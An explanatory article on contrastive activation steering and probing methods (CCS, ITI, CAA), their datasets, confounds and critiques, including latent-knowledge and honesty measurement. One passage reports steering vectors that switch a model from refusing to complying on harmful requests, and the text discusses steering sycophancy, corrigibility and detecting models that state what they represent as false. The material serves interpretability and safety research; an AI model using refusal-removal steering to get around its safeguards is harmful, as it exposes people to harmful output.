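# Contrastive activation steering for truthfulness and style: how ITI, CCS and CAA work, how they differ and what they have been shown to do

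## Reading a direction and steering with it: the three methods in outline

Contrastive activation steering changes what a language model writes by altering its activations, the numbers it computes internally, without retraining the model or changing the prompt. To find out which way to push the activations, researchers run the model on contrasting examples, such as true and false answers to the same questions or formal and casual versions of the same sentences, and look for a direction that separates the two groups. They can also use this direction to measure where the activations already lie. Of three well-known methods, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), from 2022, measures activations, while Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) and Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), both from 2023, push them.

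### From tokens to activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in some large ones. Each token's vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the computation.

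Each layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron. The attention heads run in parallel and move information between tokens. In the sentence "The trophy didn't fit because it was too big", they let the vector for "it" carry information about the trophy. Each head works in its own small space, often only 64 or 128 numbers wide, and the layer then projects the head's output back to full width and adds it to the sum. The multilayer perceptron works on each token's vector separately.

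This design makes it easy to intervene. The residual stream only carries what the layers have put there, and each contribution persists until a later layer removes it. Every layer adds a vector to the stream, and an experimenter can do the same, as in CAA. Because the attention heads contribute separate terms to the sum, an experimenter can also alter a few of them and leave the others alone, as in ITI.

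### Properties as directions

An activation is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is an arrow w in that space. The dot product w·x multiplies w and the activation x entry by entry and adds up the products, giving a number for how far x lies along w. If true statements mostly give high numbers and false ones mostly give low numbers, then truth, or something that goes along with truth in those examples, varies along w.

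The linear representation hypothesis is the general claim that models represent meaningful properties in this way. The standard illustration comes from word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed vector represented gender.

The idea that networks represent features as directions is still a hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, separate a strong form, on which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak form, on which some are. The strong form has clear counterexamples. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for instance, arrange the days of the week around a circle. The weak form survives, partly because it is hard to refute. Even so, a direction for sentiment in one model is no evidence of a direction for truth in another. How well a linear classifier detects a property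 can also depend on how the property is worded. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model of the board game Othello, in which linear classifiers told black stones from white ones with only 62 to 75% accuracy but told "my" stones from "yours" with 99%. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses, which differ in which representations they count as the same.

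A single direction seems to capture truth only roughly. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, the paper that introduced ITI, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) found the direction that best separated true from false answers in one attention head of LLaMA-7B, then searched for a second direction at right angles to it. The second direction also separated the answers better than chance, and the two groups overlapped heavily even when both directions were used. The researchers concluded that truth occupies a subspace rather than a single line.

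### Reading and steering

The claim that a property can be read along a direction is separate from the claim that adding the direction changes the property. In a 2024 formalisation discussed by Lee and colleagues, Park and co-workers proved that the two claims coincide under a suitable way of measuring lengths and angles, but only for a model's last layer. Steering tends to work best in the middle layers, where the proof doesn't apply, so one has to test whether adding a direction changes the property.

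Reading a direction uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. A linear probe computes w·x + b, where x is the activation vector, w is a weight vector and b is a constant, and maps the result to a value between 0 and 1 that can serve as a probability. Probing doesn't change the model's computation. Steering replaces x with x + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is its strength, and the model then continues from the new value.

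*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed CCS for reading. CCS was designed to answer yes-no questions from a model's activations without labels for the right answers, and it does not change what the model writes. Li and colleagues proposed ITI for steering, and *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) proposed CAA for the same purpose. ITI uses probes, but only to decide which attention heads to alter.

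A direction that separates true from false answers well may still be poor for steering. Li and colleagues compared several directions on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Its combined score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, so a model that replies "I have no comment" to everything scores poorly. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% without steering. With each direction applied at its own best strength, the model scored 31.2% with a random direction, 33.4% with a CCS direction, and 34.8% with the weights of a supervised probe. It scored 42.3% with the difference between the average activations on true and on false answers. The probe direction, which was trained to classify answers, therefore steered much less effectively than a simple difference of averages. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language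 Models* (2026) calls this the earliest form of a "read/write dissociation". The result comes from one model and one benchmark, but later work suggests the same.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), for example, breaks a published true/false probe down into finer components of the activations and deletes selected groups of them. Deleting components chosen partly for how they activate flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as deleting those closest to the probe's direction. A readable direction may even be what *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls epiphenomenal, meaning that it is present in the activations but has no causal link to the output. Steering therefore counts as a stronger causal test than reading a direction.

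Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, inserted wrong intermediate results into chains of arithmetic and trained probes to detect them. The probes distinguished corrupted chains from clean ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking). Among the corrupted chains, the same probes were close to chance at predicting which would end in a wrong answer. This doesn't show that the model ignores the information, because a signal present in every corrupted chain can't separate those that end in a wrong answer from those that don't. But the probes would work poorly as a warning of wrong answers.

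### The gap between knowing and telling

The case for looking inside a model for truth rests on the claim that models sometimes represent a correct answer they do not give. Burns and colleagues explain how training could cause this. Training on human text can teach a model to reproduce human misconceptions, and training on human ratings can reward errors that the raters miss. Since representing truth is still useful for many tasks, the model's activations might represent it even when the output is false.

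They tried to produce such a case by opening their prompts with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS on its activations did not lose accuracy (82.1% before, 83.8% after). But according to a footnote, correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models, so UnifiedQA may have done worse because the opening was unfamiliar, not because it was misleading.

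Li and colleagues found a gap of about 40 percentage points between probe accuracy and generation accuracy for LLaMA-7B on TruthfulQA. Probe accuracy is how often a probe on the activations correctly classifies an answer as true or false, and generation accuracy is how often the model's own answers are right. The probe on the best single head was 83.3% accurate. Some of the gap probably comes from differences between the two tasks. A probe that guesses scores 50%, whereas a model writing free text has no such baseline, and judging an answer is usually easier than producing one.

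Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, removed it by giving both sides the same task of ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The external score could use only the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, while the internal score came from a linear probe on the model's activations. They tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or who married whom. The internal score ranked answers better for all three models, by a relative 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts.

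Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of this supposedly hidden knowledge is visible in the model's output scores. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions, half of them valid, followed from its premises. The model answered YES every time, yet a probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96. The margin of YES over NO in the model's output scores also tended to be higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89, but it was always large enough to produce a YES. Requiring a larger margin for YES raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's AUROC was 0.076 higher than that of the output scores in this model, but only 0.008 higher in a model with 8 billion parameters.

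This does not refute the result in *Inside-Out*. A misplaced cutoff cannot explain a gap in ranking, because ranking doesn't use a cutoff, and recalling an obscure spouse is a different task from checking an inference. It does affect how to interpret the 40-point gap that Li and colleagues measured, because a gap between a probe and a model's written answers is not enough to show that the knowledge is available only from the model's internal activations. Steering could be useful in either case, since it only needs to change the answer, whatever kept the model from giving the right one.

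For style, the appeal of steering is control. There is no such gap to close, because a casual sentence is not a mistake. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) imagine a model trained on the writing of eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. They conjecture that no prompt may be able to get eloquent mathematics from this model, because it has never seen any, but that intervening on its activations might switch on both abilities at once.

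### Truthfulness and honesty

Truthfulness and honesty are different targets, and a method that improves one may not improve the other. *Representation Engineering* (2023) calls a model truthful if its statements match the facts, and honest if they match what the model itself represents as true. A model that represents "the Great Wall is visible from the Moon" as true and writes that sentence is honest but not truthful. If it represents the sentence as false and writes it anyway, it is neither. An untrue answer can therefore come from a failure of capability or from dishonesty. TruthfulQA checks answers only against the facts, so its scores don't distinguish the two. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) scores honesty by comparing a model's statements with its beliefs, and separately compares those beliefs with the truth.

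All this assumes that models have something like beliefs. *Truthful AI* (2021) called it unclear whether beliefs could be ascribed to systems such as GPT-3, but *The MASK Benchmark* cites growing evidence that models hold beliefs which affect their answers.

ITI takes its labels from TruthfulQA's reference answers, so its target is truthfulness, though it is unlikely to elicit a fact that the model does not represent. CCS uses no labels and looks for whatever the model itself treats as true, which is closer to honesty. In CAA, the examples determine the target.

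### The three methods side by side

| | CCS | ITI | CAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original purpose | Reading: answer yes-no questions from activations | Steering: make answers more truthful | Steering: strengthen or weaken a chosen behaviour, such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless) |
| Labels needed | None to fit the direction, but the user must still settle which end means "true" | A true/false label for every answer | For every pair, which answer shows the behaviour |
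| Where activations are read | Last token, usually in the last layer | Output of each attention head, at the last token of the question and answer | Residual stream at one layer, at the answer letter (A or B) |
| How the direction is computed | Fit a probe whose probabilities for "Yes" and "No" are confident and add up to one | Average on true answers minus average on false ones, separately for each head | Average of the differences within the pairs |
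| Where it is added | Nowhere | Outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes, for each token the model generates | Residual stream at one layer, at every token after the prompt |

CAA grew out of Activation Addition, in which Turner and colleagues took a single pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the activations on one from those on the other, and added the scaled difference to the residual stream. This did not work consistently across behaviours and prompts, so Panickssery and colleagues, including Turner, used hundreds of pairs to reduce the noise in the steering vector.

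## Choosing the contrasting examples

A direction computed from contrasting examples captures every average difference between the two groups, whether or not the researcher intended it. Suppose the activations in the i-th pair differ by t + s + eᵢ, where t is the effect of the property of interest, such as truth; s is the effect of any other difference that recurs in every pair, such as a particular last word; and eᵢ is the effect of whatever differs in that pair alone. Averaging over n pairs shrinks the eᵢ terms roughly in proportion to 1/√n, which is why CAA uses hundreds of pairs. Averaging doesn't reduce s, so a thousand pairs with the same flaw give a precise estimate of t + s rather than of t.

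*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) gives an example from image generation, in which prompts that pair a young woman with an old man produce an "age" direction that also changes the person's gender. Pairs matched for gender would fix this, but some traits naturally occur together. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that toxic text usually has negative sentiment, so a toxicity direction may include some sentiment however carefully one picks the examples.

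### One question in three formats

The table below shows one question in the format of each method. Panickssery and colleagues used the original version for CAA, and it concerns a magical map from the Harry Potter books.

| Method | Text given to the model | Label |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | Did the Marauder's Map help bring the United States into World War I? Yes | None |
| CCS | Did the Marauder's Map help bring the United States into World War I? No | None |
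| ITI | Did the Marauder's Map help bring the United States into World War I? No, the map is fictional. | True |
| ITI | Did the Marauder's Map help bring the United States into World War I? Yes, it swayed the government. | False |
| CAA | Did the Marauder's Map help bring the United States into World War I? (A) No, the map is fictional. (B) Yes, it swayed the government. (A) | Truthful |
| CAA | Did the Marauder's Map help bring the United States into World War I? (A) No, the map is fictional. (B) Yes, it swayed the government. (B) | Hallucination |

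The two texts in a CCS pair differ only in the last word. ITI uses whole sentences and compares group averages, so a question doesn't need equal numbers of true and false answers. In CAA, both prompts contain both answers and differ only in the final letter.

A letter means nothing by itself, so CAA depends on the model connecting each letter with the option it stands for. To check this, Panickssery and colleagues let Llama 2 7B Chat continue writing after each letter. The model usually justified the chosen option. For instance, when a Sikh user asked about religion, it endorsed the user's faith after the sycophantic letter, and after the other letter it wrote that many paths could also lead to fulfilment.

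### Sources and sizes

For CCS, Burns and colleagues converted ten existing datasets into questions with two possible answers. The tasks include classifying reviews, finishing stories and checking whether one sentence implies another. A film review becomes "Is the sentiment of this example positive or negative?", followed by either "positive" or "negative". The researchers sampled 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 from the smallest, and fitted the probe on 60% of them, using about nine prompt wordings per dataset. CCS sometimes worked when fitted on a single pair, though the results then varied widely between datasets. The fitting needs no labels, but the researchers used labels to balance the datasets so that each answer was right equally often, which someone with unlabelled questions could not do.

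TruthfulQA, the source of ITI's examples, has on average 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers per question. Li and colleagues reorganised them into 5,918 pairs, each made up of a question and one answer labelled true or false. They report that ITI needs as few as 40 samples. These appear to be 40 questions, or 5% of the benchmark, which would be roughly 300 labelled answers. They used about 40 more questions for validation. With this data, ITI raised LLaMA-7B's combined score from 30.5% to 43.5%. The 42.3% mentioned earlier came from a different test procedure that used half of the questions to find the directions, so the extra data seems to have added little.

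The CAA sets range from 290 pairs for corrigibility, a model's willingness to let people correct or change it, to 1,000 each for sycophancy and hallucination. Panickssery and colleagues set aside another 50 questions per behaviour for testing. They took most of the questions from Anthropic's published evaluation sets and had GPT-4 write the sets for hallucination and refusal.

The hallucination set contains two kinds of question. In "unprompted" hallucination, the model makes something up in response to a sound question, as in the table above. In "contextually-triggered" hallucination, the question contains a falsehood and the model builds on it. One example is a request for evidence of the map's influence, which presupposes that the map was involved in the war. The two answer options are a rejection of that premise and a claim that the map provided "invaluable intelligence".

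In both of the paper's printed examples, the truthful option contradicts something that the hallucinated option accepts. If that holds across the set, the vector measures willingness to contradict as well as accuracy. ITI probably has a similar problem, because TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions and a true answer will often be a denial. Some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are "I have no comment", so declining to answer also counts as true. ITI has no step that removes such differences, which may help explain why Li and colleagues found that stronger steering made answers more truthful but less helpful.

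### Keeping the last word out of the direction

In CCS, the most obvious difference within a pair is the word "Yes" or "No", and a probe could satisfy the method's requirements by detecting nothing else. If it gave every "Yes" a probability of 1 and every "No" a probability of 0, its answers would be confident and would add up to one, but they would carry no information about which answer is right. Burns and colleagues therefore subtract a separate mean from each set before fitting the probe:

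φ̃(xᵢ⁺) = φ(xᵢ⁺) − μ⁺  and  φ̃(xᵢ⁻) = φ(xᵢ⁻) − μ⁻

Here φ(xᵢ⁺) is the activation for question i answered "Yes", φ(xᵢ⁻) is the activation for the same question answered "No", and μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the averages of the two sets. If the word "Yes" adds the same vector to every activation in its set, μ⁺ contains that vector and subtracting μ⁺ removes it. Information about whether the answer is true remains because it varies within each set, since "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others. The researchers repeat the subtraction for each prompt wording. They also rescale the activations, which matters less.

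This removes only a constant offset. If the effect of "Yes" depends on the question, part of it remains. Any other property that varies from question to question also remains, such as sentiment in COPA, a dataset about causes and effects.

Because CAA has labels, it can handle its final letters more simply, by assigning the target behaviour to A in some questions and to B in others. If A is the target answer in a fraction p of the pairs, the letters contribute (2p − 1) times the difference between the A and B activations to the average, which is zero when p is one half. If p is 1, the vector contains the full difference between the letters, and adding it would make the model favour A whatever the options are. Some steered models show a bias towards one answer token. Burns and colleagues take the same precaution in their topic-classification tasks by picking at random whether "choice 1" or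 "choice 2" is the correct answer.

Panickssery and colleagues also check each dataset with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. They plot the activations at the answer letter along the top two directions. The points always separate by letter (letter clustering). In a useful dataset, they should also separate by whether the chosen option shows the behaviour (behavioural clustering). If they separate only by letter, either the questions do not capture the behaviour or the layer is too early. For the behaviours they studied, behavioural clustering appeared about a third of the way through the layers, often abruptly. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the refusal examples formed no clear behavioural clusters at layer 9 and obvious ones at layer 10.

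The plot can reveal a bad dataset, but clear separation doesn't prove that the dataset is good. If every hallucinated option also agrees with the user, the points will separate just as clearly, and a reader can't tell from the plot whether the separation reflects hallucination or agreement.

### Style and the content that comes with it

Style runs through a whole text, so a researcher cannot confine the contrast to one final word. The simplest approach uses labelled corpora. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), for example, averages the activations over samples of a target style, such as joyful writing, and subtracts the averages for contrasting styles. This requires no matched texts, but if the joyful samples are about holidays more often than the others, the vector will partly encode holidays.

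In scientific abstracts, much of what lets a classifier identify an author is the author's subject rather than their style. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, trained a classifier to recognise which of 203 authors had written an abstract. It was right for 53.2% of real abstracts, compared with 0.5% for guessing. They then had a language model write abstracts of the same papers in its own default style, from outlines and with no information about the author. The classifier still identified the right author 31.0% of the time. A vector that contrasts one author with others will therefore pick up subject as well as style.

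Popp and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the activations on the model's default abstract from those on the author's abstract of the same paper, which cancels out the topic. In their tests, the resulting vectors matched or outperformed vectors made by contrasting one style with a fixed set of others. But every pair now contrasts human writing with machine writing, so each author's vector probably includes some of that general difference as well as the author's own style.

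When no matched texts exist, researchers can look for matches among the activations. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) collects activations for individual tokens from a positive and a negative dataset and pairs them by nearest-neighbour search. Subtracting one neighbour from the other should then largely cancel the content they share.

Paired rewrites give more control, because a model can be asked to change one aspect of a text and keep its meaning. In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) take a sample of an author's writing and prompt a model to rewrite it with the opposite value on one aspect, such as literal instead of figurative language. They sample four rewrites for each aspect and average the differences. Tone and vocabulary were easy to isolate. Structure and perspective (such as first or third person) were harder,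 because changing them tended to change other aspects too.

A researcher can also put opposed system prompts, such as "write formally" and "write casually", before the same request. Subtracting the activations cancels out the shared request, but not differences in the instructions' wording. An activation read at the end of the prompt may also reflect the instruction to write casually more than casual writing itself. Reading the activations from the replies avoids this, but any difference in the replies' length or content enters the vector.

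*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses a similar design, with about 50 pairs per behaviour. A shared template presents the same prompt with the behaviour either expressed or suppressed. The study also screens its prompt sets, keeping a set only if steering with it changes a judge's score for the intended behaviour by at least 1.5 times the largest cross-behaviour effect in a trial run. This can catch a confound that went unnoticed when the pairs were written, if one of the judge's other scores measures it.

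### Selecting examples and cleaning the vector

The contrasting examples can also come from the model's own training data. In *Genesis Steering*, Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026) tested this for refusal with Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data is public. They built one vector from each of seven safety datasets, three of which had been used to train Tülu. Each vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on 128 requests paired with refusals in the dataset and on 128 paired with compliant answers. They read the activations at the end of each request, before any answer, so the vectors also capture how harmful requests differ from harmless ones.

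They then counted how often each vector could switch the model from refusing to complying on harmful requests, and from complying to refusing on harmless ones. A prompt counted if any of the tested strengths worked, which can overstate how well a deployed system would do, since it would have to use one strength for every prompt. Averaged over the two kinds of request, vectors from Tülu's own training data succeeded on 92.4% to 99.0% of prompts, and those from other datasets on 73.0% to 97.7%.

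The choice of dataset clearly matters, but the control experiment weakens the case that Tülu's training data works better because Tülu was trained on it. The ordering was the same on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is not known to have trained on any of the seven datasets. The average advantage of Tülu's training data was even larger there, at 9.0 percentage points compared with 6.6 on Tülu. A single weak dataset, Do-Not-Answer, also accounts for most of the gap on Tülu. Without it, the external average rises from 89.1% to 94.5%, close to the 95.7% for the training data.

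Many developers do not publish their fine-tuning data, so Bodin and colleagues also tried to guess which examples a model had been fine-tuned on, using scores based largely on the probability the model assigns to each response. On Tülu, the 128 top-scoring examples of each kind beat random selections by only 0.9 to 1.4 percentage points. On Llama, the top-scoring examples did worse than random selections by 5.8 to 45.4 points. Random selection is safer unless there is good reason to think the pool contains the model's training data.

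Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, leave the examples as they are and clean the vector. Their method, Contrastive Covariance Steering, is unrelated to Contrast-Consistent Search despite sharing its initials. It needs examples of the target concept and of other concepts, and works in three steps:

1. Average the activations for each concept, and average those averages to get a grand mean. The starting vector δ runs from the grand mean to the target's mean.
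2. For every concept, compute a scatter matrix S, which records how far its activations spread from the grand mean in each direction. Then form A = S(target) − r·S(others), where S(others) is the average over the other concepts and r sets how heavily to penalise their spread.
3. Find the k leading eigenvectors of A, which are the directions where the target spreads most relative to the others. Keep only the part of δ that lies along them.

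The penalty in the second step is meant to remove directions for topic, length and formatting, because these vary within the other concepts too. The method therefore can't detect a confound that appears only with the target. For example, if some of the true answers decline to comment and none of the false ones do, the penalty could fail to remove that difference.

Xenos and colleagues tested the method by planting a confound in data for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark that rates responses from 0 to 2 on how well they express the concept, follow the instruction and read fluently. In one version of the data, about 90% of the examples came from a single cluster of topics. The uncleaned vector δ then pointed largely along the planted topic direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated), and its score was 0.306, down 46% from 0.565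 on balanced data. The cleaned vector had a similarity of 0.07 and scored 0.543, which was 12% below its own score on balanced data. Deleting the topic direction, which requires knowing the topics, gave a score of 0.583.

The advantage also appeared without a planted confound. Across three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters and four benchmarks, the cleaned vectors outperformed six other steering methods in all 12 combinations. On TruthfulQA, Gemma-2-9B's combined score was 79.5 without steering, 84.8 with a plain mean difference and 92.2 with the cleaned vector. The researchers tuned k and r for each concept, but with one fixed setting the cleaned vectors still scored highest in 10 of the 12 combinations. On AxBench, examples of five to ten other concepts were enough to get most of the benefit. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better on that benchmark, scoring 0.97 to 1.05, depending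 on the model, against 0.78 to about 0.86 for the cleaned vectors.

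## Finding a truth direction without labels: CCS

CCS relies on the fact that if "Yes" is the right answer to a question, "No" is the wrong one. Burns and colleagues expected few other properties that a model represents to reverse so reliably between the two answers. They reasoned that a direction that puts the two answers to every question on opposite sides probably tracks truth. Most of the later dispute is about how many other properties also reverse.

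### The algorithm

1. Answer each question both ways, run the model on the two texts and take the activation at the last token of each. Subtract each set's mean to get φ̃(xᵢ⁺) for "Yes" and φ̃(xᵢ⁻) for "No".
2. Apply the same linear probe to both activations: p = σ(w·φ̃ + b). The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Call the results p⁺ and p⁻. They stand for the probability that each text is true.
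3. Compute the consistency loss, (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)², which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one.
4. Compute the confidence loss, min(p⁺, p⁻)², which is zero when at least one of the probabilities is zero.
5. Add the two losses, average over all pairs and adjust w and b step by step to make the result as small as possible. Burns and colleagues do this from ten random starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss.
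6. To answer a question, average the two estimates that "Yes" is right: p̃ = ½(p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)). Answer "Yes" if p̃ is above 0.5.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In the first row, p̃ is ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes". The second and third rows show that the method needs both losses because a probe that ignores its input can minimize either one alone. Always outputting 0.5 gives zero consistency loss, and always outputting 0 gives zero confidence loss.

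The last two rows have the same loss but give opposite answers, so the fitted probe sorts the questions into two groups but does not show which group is "Yes". Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labeling the groups on the test set and reported the higher accuracy. This uses the test labels for only one choice, but it keeps the reported accuracy from falling below 50%. Random guesses on 400 test questions, scored this way, would average about 52%.

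One can make this choice without labels by using conjunctions. Joining a true claim and a false one with "and" produces a false statement, so if one joins a claim from each group, the group where the probe puts the result should be the false one. Burns and colleagues suggested this method, and Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang used it in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model* to make CCS fully unsupervised.

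Neither loss is specific to truth. If one text in every pair has some property and the other lacks it, a probe that detects this property can reach the same low loss as one that detects truth.

The outputs are also not probabilities in the usual sense. A pair at 0.6 and 0.4 has a loss of 0.16, and a pair at 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 0.0001. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) point out in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that training therefore pushes the probe towards certainty however uncertain the model is. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) applied CCS separately to the two halves of UnifiedQA, the encoder, which reads the prompt, and the decoder, which writes the answer. On BoolQ, a set of yes-no questions about text passages, the encoder probe gave much more confident outputs but was right only 52.3% of the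 time, compared with 97.8% for the decoder probe.

Fry and colleagues also simplify the decision rule. The average p̃ is above 0.5 exactly when p⁺ > p⁻, which is equivalent to w·(φ̃(xᵢ⁺) − φ̃(xᵢ⁻)) > 0. The constant b cancels, so the answer depends only on the difference between the two activations in a pair. CCS can therefore answer questions correctly even when no single boundary separates all the true texts from all the false ones.

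### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. It answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average, compared with 83.7% for a supervised probe. Zero-shot answers, in which the model picks the answer it assigns the higher probability without seeing worked examples, were correct 62.8% of the time. Calibration, which shifts the cutoff so that each answer comes up half the time, raised this to 67.2%.

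These averages cover only five of the models. Burns and colleagues left out T0 because its training had included nine of the ten datasets. With T0, calibrated zero-shot answers were 90.5% accurate and CCS was 77.6% accurate.

The four-point advantage comes largely from one model, T5, on which CCS scored 71.5% and zero-shot 58.8%. The average gain over the other four was 1.9 points, and CCS did 2.2 points worse than zero-shot on RoBERTa. CCS scored 61.7% on GPT-J, against 56.0% for zero-shot. GPT-J was the only model in the test that had the decoder-only design most current language models use. The accuracy of CCS varied less with prompt wording, with a standard deviation of 3.2 points compared with 6.1 for zero-shot.

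The best evidence that CCS had found something general is that its probes worked on tasks they were not fitted on. A probe fitted only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% accuracy across the datasets, slightly more than probes fitted and tested on the same dataset. A probe that had learned only which of two labels was more common in the reviews would not have transferred to tasks with different labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that the direction is easier to find on easy tasks, such as judging a review, because right and wrong answers differ most clearly there.

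Misleading prompts made UnifiedQA's own answers worse but not those of CCS. This test has other weaknesses besides the similar effect of correctly answered questions. CCS kept its accuracy only on the encoder's activations. On the decoder's, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as that of the zero-shot answers. The result also depends on one model, because most of the others barely reacted to the misleading questions. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that actively deceive, because they knew of no suitable test at the time.

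### How much the loss contributes

The contrast pairs may matter more than the two losses. Burns and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, which uses PCA to find the direction along which the differences within pairs vary most. This method doesn't use probabilities or explicitly require consistency, but it scored 70.1%, only 1.1 points less than CCS.

Fry and colleagues compared several methods on five datasets, using activations from UnifiedQA's encoder and decoder, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. CCS averaged 71.0% accuracy, PCA 73.1% and a supervised probe 86.7%. Random directions, chosen without looking at any data, averaged 63.9% and did slightly better than CCS on GPT-Neo. Subtracting one text's activation from that of a nearly identical text cancels most of what they share, so much of the remaining difference may relate to which answer is right. This could explain why random directions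 do so well. Fry and colleagues conclude that the contrast pairs drive the success of CCS and that many different loss functions would work.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why PCA comes so close. Let a and b be the positions of a pair's two activations along some direction. Both have an average of zero, because CCS subtracts the means, so the variance of their difference is

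Var(a − b) = E[a²] + E[b²] − 2E[ab]

where E stands for the average over pairs. The first two terms are large when activations lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when a and b have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. PCA looks for the direction with the largest total, so it includes both requirements without stating them.

The two methods can still find different directions. Fry and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of only 0.17 between the PCA and CCS directions, even though their accuracies were close. Directions from separate CCS runs had a similarity of 0.78. If directions this different can classify answers about equally well, accuracy alone isn't enough to identify one of them as the model's truth direction.

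### Negation and other properties that reverse

Levinstein and Herrmann tested CCS on LLaMA 30B using plain sentences and their negations, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes reached a very low loss but were only 50% to 57% accurate. In the last layer, the probe gave sentences without a negation an average probability of 0.968 and sentences with one 0.035. It had mostly learned to detect negation, even though the researchers had subtracted each group's mean activation to prevent this.

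These averages come from a small neural network. A linear probe would probably struggle to separate the two sets of training sentences this cleanly, because subtracting each set's mean makes it give both sets the same average score before the sigmoid. A neural network can also use differences in how the two sets are spread out. However, Levinstein and Herrmann tried a variety of methods and settings, and accuracy stayed low.

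Training with labels did not solve the problem of negation. Supervised probes trained on unnegated statements about other subjects were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of such facts, which is worse than guessing.

The paper's wider argument applies to any type of probe. The probability that a claim is true and the probability that it isn't add up to one, and the same holds for other properties, such as "true and commonly believed" or "believed by most people". A probe could track either of these properties and satisfy the consistency requirement perfectly. Further rules of probability would exclude some candidates, but Levinstein and Herrmann argue that they would not come close to singling out truth.

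Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove a stronger version in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They show that a probe can track any yes-no property of the questions and still have zero loss. For example, a probe could output 1 for the "Yes" text and 0 for the "No" text when a question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse when the number is odd. Every pair gets one 1 and one 0, so the total loss is zero. Their second theorem uses a slightly corrected version of the loss. It shows that for any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss as the first.

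The theorems cover every conceivable probe, but a linear probe on real activations can produce only some of these patterns. Burns and colleagues had made the empirical claim that few features in a language model would be consistent in this way. The theorems show that the loss alone can't support that claim. Whether CCS finds truth in practice depends on which features the activations contain and which are most prominent.

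### Random words and other people's opinions

To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to prompts and fitted each method from 50 random starting points. They used several models, including the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla.

In the simplest distraction, half of a set of prompts about film reviews ended with the random word "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". CCS had classified the reviews well without these words, but with them its accuracy fell to chance, and many of the probes predicted with 100% accuracy which word the prompt contained. PCA and k-means, a standard method for sorting points into clusters, failed in the same way.

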